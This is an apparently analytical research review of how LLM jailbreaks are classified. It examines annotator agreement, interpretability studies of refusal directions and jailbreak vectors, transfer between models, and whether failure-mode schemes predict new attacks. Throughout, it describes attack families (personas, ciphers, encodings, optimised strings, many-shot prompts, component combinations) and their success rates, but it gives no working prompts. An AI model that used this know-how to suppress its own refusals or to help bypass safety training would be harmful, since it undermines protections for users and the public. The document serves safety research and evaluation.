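All of these rules depend on people applying the labels consistently. Researchers have measured agreement for some pattern schemes, but they use different statistics, and a high score can mean little if one class is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

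$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose that two people each label 97% of a collection as pretending, which is roughly the share in Liu and colleagues' collection, and agree on 96% of the prompts. They would agree on about 94% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.31.

The highest agreement reported between people using a pattern scheme is 0.873, which Yu and colleagues found for two people applying their five categories. A language model's PIAtlas labels matched the first author's with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, but micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. Because instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of the benchmark templates, giving every template only that label would score about 0.68, by a calculation from the published class shares. The real scores are well above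 this, but it is fairer to compare the 0.97 with 0.68 than with zero.

Models also label consistently across repeated runs. Two runs of the PIAtlas labelling on 64 records matched at 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reports an average overlap of 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, apparently between repeated labelling runs by a language model. This consistency helps with large collections, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

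Damianakis and Psounis also used software to group their 4,663 templates without the labels. They instructed it to represent how each prompt was built instead of what it asked for. The resulting groups matched the labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 without the instruction. But templates from different benchmarks with identical technique labels landed in the same group in only 0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs. The software was evidently still influenced by each benchmark's writing style, so its groups offer only limited support for the labels.

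Other agreement figures in the jailbreak literature measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded or what harm it requested, not on its technique. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judging attack success reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 items. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cites a similar statistic of 0.823 for three annotators making the same judgment on a 400-item dataset. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports a kappa of just 0.053 among six language models under the heading of attack taxonomy, but the models were labelling the kind of cyber harm requested.

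Labels for causes may be much less reliable than labels for patterns. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested GPT-5 on 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak. GPT-5 saw each conversation without the final response and was asked which techniques were likely to make the target model comply. On average, it named 22% of the families in the human labels, or 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. These figures are an imperfect measure of agreement, because the humans had labelled the techniques a conversation contained, while GPT-5 had to pick out the ones likely to work.

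There appears to be no published measurement of how well annotators agree when classifying prompts as competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues labelled thousands of responses by hand, but only for whether the model refused, not for which failure mode was responsible. The published disagreements over distracting tasks and optimised strings suggest that annotators would agree poorly if they had only the prompt. A fair study would also have to give them ablation results, which nobody has produced for most known jailbreak prompts.

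## Whether the classes match anything inside the model

Most labels for why a jailbreak works come from reading prompts and responses. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the computation between the two. If a class corresponds to a real cause, its prompts should share some internal pattern that prompts in other classes lack. Such findings describe internal processes, so they are only indirect evidence of which flaw in training let a prompt through.

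### Reading and changing activations

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, several thousand of them even in a small chat model. A stack of layers then updates each token's list in turn, using that token and the ones before it. These numbers are called activations, and they differ for every prompt, while the model's weights stay the same after training. The model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token.

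One can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which some concepts correspond roughly to directions. To find a direction $r$ for refusal, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r=\text{mean activation (harmful)}-\text{mean activation (harmless)}.$$

A new prompt then gets a score for how far its activations point along $r$.

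A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations labeled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless", and test on prompts it hasn't seen. A linear probe divides the activation space with a single flat boundary. Non-linear probes can pick out more complicated regions, such as the set of points that are high on one feature only when they are low on another. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations probably also contain information about whether a prompt is in French, but that needn't affect whether the model refuses.

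Researchers test what the model uses by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the response changes. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the first measures refusal. Removing the refusal direction gives (0, 4), and adding to it might give (5, 4). If the model stops refusing after the removal and refuses harmless requests after the addition, the direction affects refusal.

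### Evidence for a common effect

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of test on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it led the models to answer many harmful requests they had refused, while adding more of it led them to refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

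Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, an optimised string, on the smallest model. Adding the string to 128 harmful requests lowered their refusal scores to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left the scores high. With the optimised string added, the parts of the model that normally contributed most to refusal drew information from the string instead of the request. They tested only one string on one model and don't claim that other jailbreaks work the same way.

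Later work suggests that one direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off without being the only one involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Adding any of them had much the same effect, however, because as refusals of harmful requests increased, so did refusals of harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

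Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, asked whether a correction derived from one type of attack would work on others. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four open chat models. For each type that worked well, they measured how the jailbreak changed the activations at the end of the prompt, and averaged the change over many requests to get a "jailbreak vector". They then reran 20 successful prompts of each type while subtracting one of the vectors from the activations.

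The corrections worked across types of jailbreak. When Ball and colleagues subtracted their vectors, an average of 0% to 14% of the prompts still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. Corrections also carried over between attacks that Wei and colleagues had classed as competing objectives and ones they had classed as mismatched generalization. When Ball and colleagues instead added the vectors to plain harmful requests, 27% to 93% of the requests succeeded, compared with at most 19% with a random vector.

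This is good evidence that the attacks have something in common, but it has two weaknesses. First, Ball and colleagues left out encoding attacks, which were Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization. Second, subtracting a jailbreak vector may make a model more likely to refuse any request, in which case the correction would work on every attack regardless of its mechanism. The random vector doesn't rule this out. A better control would be to apply the same correction to harmless requests and count the refusals.

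He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, reached a similar conclusion after testing seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and identified the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to words of refusal and agreement. They report that jailbreaks weaken the refusal heads, strengthen the agreement heads and make harmful prompts look harmless to the probes. Larger shifts in the heads went with more harmless-looking prompts, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model.

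Part of that correlation comes from the method, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on words they had derived from the probes. He et al. also caution that their probes' accuracy isn't evidence of what causes a refusal.

Their results for individual attacks vary more than their summary suggests. They scaled the activity of the refusal head so that a plain harmful request scores 1. In 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, the score stayed at 0.95 or above. On the smaller Llama 2 model, an optimised string and an attack in which another language model rewrites the request both left it at 0.9997, while an attack built on nested fiction cut it to 0.10. An attack that rewrites and disguises the request cut it to 0.38 on that model but left it at 1.00 on Vicuna 7B, which was made by further training a Llama model, so the same attack can have quite different internal effects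 even on related models. The agreement signal was more consistent, rising in all 35 combinations, although in some it barely moved.

### Evidence for differences

The activations also differ by type of attack. When Ball and colleagues plotted how each jailbreak changed them, prompts of the same type formed clusters, even those with optimised strings, which each had different gibberish attached. On the two Vicuna models, similar types were close together. For example, rules against refusing were near restrictions on style.

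Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether the signs of a successful jailbreak are the same for different attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They give the total as 10,800 prompts, but 35 times 300 is 10,500. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether it would succeed. When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right over 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

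Kirch and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar attacks by taking the ten most successful methods and leaving one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on four of the models was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. These averages appear to include one test with nothing left out, so the true averages for unfamiliar attacks may be slightly lower. Accuracy was higher on a Mistral model without explicit safety training, averaging 74% to 79%. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

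The low accuracy may also come from a difference between the training and test data. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the tests on omitted attacks apparently used all 300 prompts for each attack. On the smaller Llama model, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, well above the probes' accuracy. A probe could correctly rank the prompts from most to least likely to succeed and still have low accuracy because half of its training prompts succeeded. Scoring the probes on their rankings instead of their yes-or-no predictions would show how much of the low accuracy comes from this difference.

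Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. Without these changes, the models answered 21% of the requests on average. Pushing the activations towards what a non-linear probe had learned to associate with success raised this to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. With linear probes, the figures were 28% and 15%. The features the probes found therefore influence the response, and some of them seem to be non-linear. But these tests used plain requests, so they can't show that different attacks depend on different features. The researchers also accept that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

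### Different routes to the same effect

Ball et al. and He et al. emphasise what jailbreaks share, while Kirch et al. emphasise how they differ. Both views could be right, because different mechanisms could produce the same effect. One intervention could then work against several types of jailbreak, even if a measurement that predicts whether one type will succeed fails for another.

The similarity between jailbreak vectors leaves room for both. Ball and colleagues mostly found cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Suppose that each vector $v_i$ is the sum of a part $c$ that all attacks share and a part $u_i$ that is specific to one attack, with all of these parts at right angles and the specific parts equal in length. The similarity between any two vectors is then

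$$\frac{|c|^2}{|c|^2+|u|^2}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the shared and specific parts are equally large. Subtracting one attack's vector would remove the shared part from another attack, which may be enough to restore refusal. A classifier could still use the specific parts to tell the attacks apart. Real activations won't divide this neatly, and some of the shared part may come from something trivial, such as every jailbreak making the prompt longer.

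Studies that measure harm and refusal separately give more direct evidence for different routes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models and found that activations at the last token of the user's request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the activations mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

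To check that the harm and refusal signals were different, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether they could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Increasing the harm signal could change the answer to yes, but increasing the refusal signal tended to leave it at no. The researchers then looked at three types of jailbreak (optimised strings, persuasion and templates) and found that some lowered the refusal signal without removing the harm signal.

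Ball and colleagues also measured a "harmfulness" direction and found that most of the effective jailbreaks reduced it. But they measured it at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models mainly represent refusal. Ball and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the measurement with an average over the whole prompt, which showed a similar but weaker effect on most of the models. In both measurements, the size of the reduction didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. For example, one persona attack succeeded 97% of the time on a Qwen model despite a comparatively small reduction.

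*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both signals to compare three attacks on a Llama and a Qwen model, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the pattern in the later layers of the Llama model before it began to respond. The Qwen model behaved similarly.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
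| Request rewritten by another model | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The persona attack looks like competing objectives, since the harm signal is present but something outweighs the tendency to refuse. Disguising the request as code looks like mismatched generalization, because the model's activations are close to those for a harmless prompt.

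The rewritten request fits neither failure mode well. It also fits poorly with one statement by Chua and colleagues, that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal. In tests of the same rewriting method by He and colleagues, the refusal head kept more than 90% of its normal activity on four of five models. Perhaps a stronger push towards agreement outweighs refusal in these cases, or perhaps a model needs more than this one signal to refuse.

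The signals also change once the model starts to answer. Both signals became strong again during the responses to the persona and the rewritten request, but the model carried on answering. We would expect this if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

Researchers disagree on how to interpret these signals in terms of the two failure modes. Ball and colleagues suggest that mismatched generalization could also describe a model that detects the harm in a request but doesn't refuse it. On that reading, the persona result would fit either failure mode. Wei and colleagues didn't specify what either failure mode should look like in the activations, so these measurements can't confirm or refute the classes until someone does.

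### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack written for one model often works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this depends on how similarly the two models represent text. They ran 33 attack strategies, each with 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

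To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model, then counted how many of these neighbours the two models had in common. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer of jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

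The researchers then made some models more alike. In three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The largest increase in overlap between neighbours was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the imitating model became more successful against the other model. This makes it more likely that similarity contributes to transfer and isn't just a sign of some other resemblance.

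Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalise. Their evidence doesn't establish that deeper flaw. If two models represent text in similar ways, the gaps in their safety training could fall in similar places, so jailbreaks would also transfer more between them under mismatched generalization. The link between similar representations and transfer does fit the finding by Chang and colleagues that models with the same training data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks if their pretraining runs differed.

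The study provides little evidence about the number of classes because it mostly pools all 33 strategies. A shared representation could contain one weakness or many. One could test this by measuring transfer separately for each class and checking whether the pairs of models that share weaknesses to role-play also share weaknesses to encoding.

### A partly circular test

In all of these studies, researchers started with a named attack and asked whether its prompts had something in common inside the model. The names describe what a prompt looks like or how someone made it. For example, He et al. sort attacks into types such as gradient-based and multi-agent, which are ways of producing a prompt.

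Most types are also single templates with different requests inserted. The prompts in such a type share most of their text, so we would expect their activations to cluster. Chua and colleagues used one attack for each of their three classes, so their results can't separate the effect of using a persona from the effect of that particular persona prompt. The detectors in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) can tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but for the same reason, this isn't evidence for any particular way of dividing jailbreaks.

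A less circular test would use many prompts in each class, with as little shared wording as possible. It would also include harmless prompts with the same features, such as ordinary role-play, to check that the signature isn't just the model's representation of the genre. Researchers could also group successful attacks by their internal effects before looking at the labels, then check which scheme the groups resemble.

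These studies tested only open models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters. Safety training may work differently in larger commercial models, especially those that reason about a request before answering. The studies also covered few types of attack, from three in the most detailed comparisons to 35 in the broadest.

### One class, two or ten

Jailbreaks could be grouped into a single class because successful attacks tend to push a model towards agreement, and one correction can stop many of them. But almost any successful jailbreak will involve some internal shift towards answering, so a class based on that shift would describe the outcome without explaining how the prompt produced it.

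The clusters and the probes that failed on unfamiliar attacks give some support to a division into ten classes, similar in scale to Liu and colleagues' patterns. But the clusters could simply reflect shared wording, and the probes may have failed partly because success rates differed between attacks. Even if every type of attack has its own signature, nothing suggests that there are about ten of them or that they match Liu and colleagues' patterns.

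A scheme based on whether the model registers the harm and whether it moves towards refusing fits the evidence better than any of these. Zhao and colleagues showed that one signal can occur without the other, and Chua and colleagues found attacks that lowered one, the other or both. This scheme resembles Wei and colleagues' pair of failure modes, especially if a prompt can have both labels. However, the rewritten requests make the resemblance imperfect, and it is based on very few attacks.

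## Which scheme predicts new attacks

Someone who has classified the known jailbreak prompts can make three kinds of prediction about future ones. They can predict that a certain kind of attack is possible before anyone has written one, how often a new attack will succeed on a particular model, or that any new attack will fit an existing class.

Predictions of existence and success can fail in informative ways, but predictions of fit usually can't. The rule for updating beliefs shows why. When a researcher observes $E$, the odds on a hypothesis $H$ change by the factor

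$$\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose a researcher thinks that requests in some untried code have an 80% chance of getting through if mismatched generalization is right, and a 40% chance if it's wrong. A success would double the odds that mismatched generalization is right, and a failure would cut them to a third of their previous value. But if the classes are so broad that almost any attack would fit one of them, whether or not the theory behind them is true, both probabilities are close to 1, and the odds barely change when a new attack fits.

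Damianakis and Psounis call the coverage of their six classes "a falsifiable hypothesis" and give criteria for adding or removing a class, which is more careful than claiming that the classes cover every attack. But because the scheme has a default class, someone can refute the hypothesis only by noticing that many attacks in that class don't belong together.

### Forecasts from 2023

Wei and colleagues made several claims about attacks they hadn't tested or that didn't exist yet. The table compares three of these claims with later events.

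| Claim in 2023 | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training will miss many other encodings and languages. | By April 2025, researchers had published attacks using rare languages, several ciphers and text inside images. | Mostly borne out, though people already knew some of these tricks |
| New openings will appear as models gain abilities. | More capable models proved more vulnerable to one encoding attack, but two leading models resisted a broad test in July 2026. | Mixed |
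| A later GPT model might follow a cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow. | A 2026 test included the cipher, but only as one component among many. | Unsettled |

The claim about encodings and languages has held up best. Wei and colleagues described a "vast space of obfuscation schemes", including ciphers, altered spellings, synonyms and translation. Some of these were already known, since they credited one of the codes to a social media post and the splitting of sensitive words to an earlier paper. Translation was a riskier prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both claimed that safety training carries over between languages.

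Later work partly supports this claim. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of jailbreaks in several languages. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* lists attacks that use rare languages, ciphers or pictures made of typed characters, all of which it classifies as mismatched generalization. But a published attack doesn't necessarily get useful answers, and the translated requests that Nguyen and colleagues tested almost never did. This result is consistent with mismatched generalization, which requires a model that can handle the language, but that requirement also makes the claim harder to refute.

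In the 2023 experiment, Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether unlisted disguises exist by having the models devise their own ways of obscuring a request. Claude v1.3 came up with the encoding the researchers were already using, and GPT-4 came up with a Spanish version of a known symbol substitution. These disguises succeeded on 7 of 32 requests with GPT-4 and 4 with Claude. The attack wasn't very strong, but it showed that researchers could use the hypothesis to look for disguises instead of waiting for users to post them.

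The hypothesis also extends to new kinds of input. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* argues that giving a model vision may create openings for attacks, because developers can collect images for pretraining more easily than they can write safety examples for them. It cites attacks that put the text of a request in an image. It also reports finding no research that combined images with competing objectives, and suggests that such attacks might be possible. This is a good example of a prediction of existence, because it uses a gap in the classification to describe a possible attack before anyone has made one.

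The evidence on how growing abilities affect vulnerability is harder to interpret. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2025) found that more capable models were more vulnerable to an attack that relies on encoding, as Wei and colleagues had expected. But in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on some of the most capable models available in July 2026. They found none that worked reliably on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

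This doesn't refute the forecast, which applied only if safety training failed to keep up with new abilities. Safety training may have kept up in these two models, or filters around them may have blocked prompts that the training would have missed. A fair test would compare models that differ in ability but had the same safety training. Outsiders can't arrange that comparison for commercial systems.

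The forecast about the cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, is the most precise. GPT-4 answered 5 of 32 requests in this cipher, refused 7 and gave an unclear response to the other 20. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions written in it. Even without a theory of jailbreaks, one would expect a better model to learn a simple cipher. A more informative test would be whether a model that has learned the cipher refuses harmful requests written in it less often than the same requests in plain text.

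Timm and colleagues included the cipher among their components and found no reliable attack on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But they usually combined it with other techniques and counted only combinations that succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in some area of harm, so they would have missed a smaller gap between ciphered and plain requests.

### Attacks that nobody derived in advance

In July 2023, a few months after the experiment by Wei and colleagues, other researchers published an automated search for strings that make a model comply when added to a request. Wei and colleagues had listed access to a model's weights and automated discovery as open questions, but neither failure mode implies that a plain request followed by gibberish should work.

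Wang and colleagues classify these strings under mismatched generalization, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* classifies them under lack of robustness. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts attacks that search for a prompt in a third category, competing objectives, because the search forces a choice between safety behaviour and the harmful instruction. At most one of these can be the main reason the strings work, though each seemed reasonable to the people who proposed it.

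Long prompts filled with examples of a model complying are a less clear case. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* classifies them as competing objectives, but they could also be mismatched generalization, since older models couldn't take in such long prompts and safety training may not have included many. Wei and colleagues had tested a short version with a few examples, which they described as a mix of style restriction and prescribed opening. It succeeded on 17 of 32 requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. The many-example version extended that attack, but they didn't predict it.

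So far, mismatched generalization has been more useful than competing objectives for finding new kinds of attack. Researchers can use it to look for inputs that a model can handle but that its safety training probably didn't cover. Competing objectives narrows the search less, because countless harmless-looking instructions might make it awkward for a model to refuse. Researchers can use a list of visible patterns to predict new combinations of those patterns, but not to work out what might be missing from the list.

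### Average success by class

Predicting how well an attack will work is a different problem. If the failure modes help with this, attacks in the same class should have similar success rates on a given model. Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, each on 32 requests. The table groups 14 of them and gives each group's average success rate.

| Group | Attacks | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
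| Simple attacks, competing objectives | 4 | 26% | 13% |
| Simple attacks, mismatched generalization | 6 | 26% | 16% |
| Popular role-play prompts | 4 | 45% | 2% |

The four simple competing-objectives attacks prescribe an opening, forbid refusing, ban long words, or require an answer in JSON. The six mismatched-generalization attacks encode the request and answer, add distracting tasks, ask for an encyclopedia article, or alter the spelling in one of three ways. The averages leave out controls, ablations, the larger combinations, and attacks that needed a model's help to write.

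On GPT-4, the two failure modes have almost the same average success rate, so knowing which one applies to a simple attack doesn't help predict whether it will succeed. On Claude, the difference is about three percentage points, or one request out of 32.

Another test is to hide each of the ten simple attacks in turn and guess its result from the average of the others in its class. On GPT-4, these guesses are off by an average of 3.6 requests out of 32, compared with 3.3 when the guess is the average of all nine other attacks, whatever their class. On Claude, the errors are 5.4 with the class and 4.8 without it. In this small sample, using the class makes the guesses slightly worse.

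The classification of the JSON attack is the most doubtful, because Wei and colleagues' descriptions fit both failure modes. Moving it to mismatched generalization changes the GPT-4 averages to 23% for competing objectives and 27% for mismatched generalization, and the Claude averages to 14% and 15%.

Other disputed labels change the class averages more. Wang and colleagues put distracting tasks and encyclopedia articles under competing objectives, which raises that class's average on GPT-4 to 31% and lowers the average for mismatched generalization to 19%. Moving these two attacks creates the entire 12-point gap. A class average that depends this much on who assigned the labels isn't a useful forecast.

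The averages also hide large differences within the classes. Success on GPT-4 ranges from 22% to 34% for the competing-objectives attacks and from 9% to 44% for the others. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*'s tests, competing-objectives attacks also gave fairly uniform results, while some other categories varied more. With only four and six attacks in the two classes, a true difference of ten points between them could easily go unnoticed. The attacks are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose and wrote most of them to illustrate their two hypotheses.

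The four role-play prompts show a much larger difference, but between models. Their success rates average 45% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, three of the four succeeded on 78% to 97% of requests. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude even refused a harmless question inside these prompts. (Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, but their table shows that one succeeded on 3 of 32 requests, or 9%.)

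The failure modes don't predict this difference. Wei and colleagues count role-play prompts as competing objectives. Adding them to the simple attacks in that class raises its average success rate to 35% on GPT-4 and lowers it to 7% on Claude. Mismatched generalization then looks weaker than competing objectives on GPT-4 and stronger on Claude, but only because the two companies had dealt with role-play differently.

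The pattern label is more useful here, at least for Claude. Guessing each role-play prompt's result from the average of the other three gives an average error of 1.5 requests on Claude, compared with 3.0 when guessing from all 13 other attacks in the table. On GPT-4, the errors are 9.5 and 10.0, so the label hardly helps, mainly because AIM worked so often and Evil Confidant never did.

A pattern label can predict whether an attack will succeed when a developer has trained the model against the whole pattern, but finding out whether that has happened requires testing the model. Without that information, the label predicts success poorly, as it did in the study by Yu and colleagues.

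Forecasts also go out of date when developers release new models. Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar* (2024) compared 17 published attacks and reports a maximum success rate of 88% on Llama 3 and 55% on its successor, Llama 3.1. The attacks on both models belonged to the same classes.

### New prompts made of old parts

The strongest argument that pattern schemes can predict new attacks is that people rarely invent a jailbreak from nothing. They copy, edit and combine prompts they have seen, as most of the self-described experts in Yu and colleagues' study did. If so, a good list of components should describe most future prompts, and a record of which components work should predict which new combinations will succeed.

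Piet and colleagues tested something close to the first claim. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and tested it on the rest. The detector's only input is the text of a prompt, so in effect it learns its own pattern scheme.

The detector's performance declined slowly. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreak prompts it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, without further human labelling, it missed 0.3% in the last month. This kind of retraining works only if each week's prompts closely resemble earlier ones.

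The dataset makes later prompts look more predictable than they probably were. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts come from 76 templates on Jailbreak Chat. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them, and paired each with a harmful request. The same template could appear in both the first month and the last, so the detector may have recognised old templates rather than old components in new templates. The researchers could check this by testing the detector only on templates that first appeared after the training month.

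The detector had learned from human-written prompts, and it did far worse on prompts written by an algorithm. Piet and colleagues tested two families of machine-generated strings that weren't in the dataset against a version of the detector that they had kept retraining. It caught only 10% of the successful prompts from one family and 14% from the other.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the second claim, that known components can be used to predict successful combinations. They collected 67 components from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. They usually rewrote the published techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation and assumed the techniques could still work in new wording.

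There are more than $10^8$ valid combinations. The study tested 1,000 drawn at random and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The requests covered five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. A combination counted as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert |
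|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok and Gemini, this is strong evidence that old parts in new combinations still work. It also shows that knowledge of the parts helps predict which attacks will succeed. The expert chose components with a good record and left out those that seemed likely to fail, without tuning the combinations to any one model. The five components that the expert used most often relative to random selection all raised success rates in the random tests, where they appeared in many different combinations. The five that the expert left out had little effect or made attacks less successful.

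However, the expert's advantage may not come from labels alone. An experienced attacker also knows how to fit components together, which a list of 67 names doesn't record. A single expert chose all 500 combinations, so another might do better or worse. No one chose combinations according to the two failure modes, so we can't tell from the study whether choosing them from a theory of safety training would have worked as well as choosing them from a record of past successes.

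Combining components that had worked on other models produced no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks may still exist, because finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would be some 300,000 of the possible combinations.

The scoring may also have understated the success of some strong attacks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed the same share for every combination, one that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and wouldn't count as universal. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which the researchers expect to do better against the most robust systems.

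A component's effect can change with the model and the subject. Some components that Timm and colleagues examined raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every area of harm, while others helped only in some areas. Average success rates were much easier to predict. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas, the rates for random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. For these models, we could learn a good deal about where the next attack will work from a few random attacks in each area, even without a theory of why.

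Such knowledge can soon become outdated. In biology, ten of the expert's combinations were universal attacks on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal attacks was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

The prediction that new attacks will recombine old components can also tell us little, because with enough broadly defined components, almost any human-written prompt will look like a combination of old ones. To avoid this, researchers would have to fix the list of components before the new prompts appear, then remove whatever in each prompt isn't on the list. If the prompt still works, the old components were sufficient. If it fails, the removed part mattered and the list was incomplete.

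Even an accurate list may give the wrong idea of what attackers will choose. Damianakis and Psounis compared standard prompt-injection benchmarks with a public competition in which attackers could adapt to defences. The competitors favoured techniques that were underrepresented in the benchmarks. Jailbreak attackers may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that new prompts will have the same mix of techniques as old ones.

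### Can the failure modes be wrong?

Almost any jailbreak can be described as a case of competing objectives. Critics could say the same of mismatched generalization, since almost any new prompt differs in some way from the training examples. Together, the two failure modes would then explain every successful attack after the fact.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that a combination of familiar techniques succeeded against a small open OpenAI model in five of seven categories of harm, compared with one category for a single technique. It presents this as evidence for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combination. But the paper's definition of competing objectives includes requests presented as educational, and its attack used an educational framing, so the result could support either failure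 mode. The paper also suggests a third explanation, that the combination overloaded the model's reasoning, and its experiment did not separate the three.

The charge is fair when people count every untrained combination as a gap in coverage, because "mismatched generalization" then means only that the model failed on something it hadn't learned to refuse. But the charge applies less to some of Wei and colleagues' claims, since their predictions about encoding and other languages could both have turned out wrong.

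To make the hypotheses properly testable, researchers would need to say in advance which results would count against them. For competing objectives, the odds formula for the simplified training method offers one way to do this. In logarithms, it becomes

$$\log(\text{final odds of answering})=\log(\text{odds under the supervised model})-\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Suppose researchers write 50 opening phrases and measure how much each one raises the odds that an open model will answer, using a version of the model from before its final stage of training. If the competing objectives hypothesis is right, the phrases that raise those odds most should also tend to raise the final model's odds most. The relation wouldn't be exact, partly because the learned preference for refusing, $\Delta$, may vary with the phrase. But if the two increases were unrelated across many phrases and several models, the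 hypothesis would fail in the case its proponents consider typical.

To test mismatched generalization, researchers could choose 20 codes that are known to be absent from a model's safety data but that the model can read, as shown by its answers to harmless questions. If the model refused harmful requests in these codes as reliably as those in plain language, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers could then add half of the codes to the safety training of a copy of the model. The success rate of attacks using those codes should fall, and by more than that of attacks that rely on opening phrases. If both rates fell equally, the failure modes might still describe real weaknesses, but the distinction between them would no longer help to predict anything.

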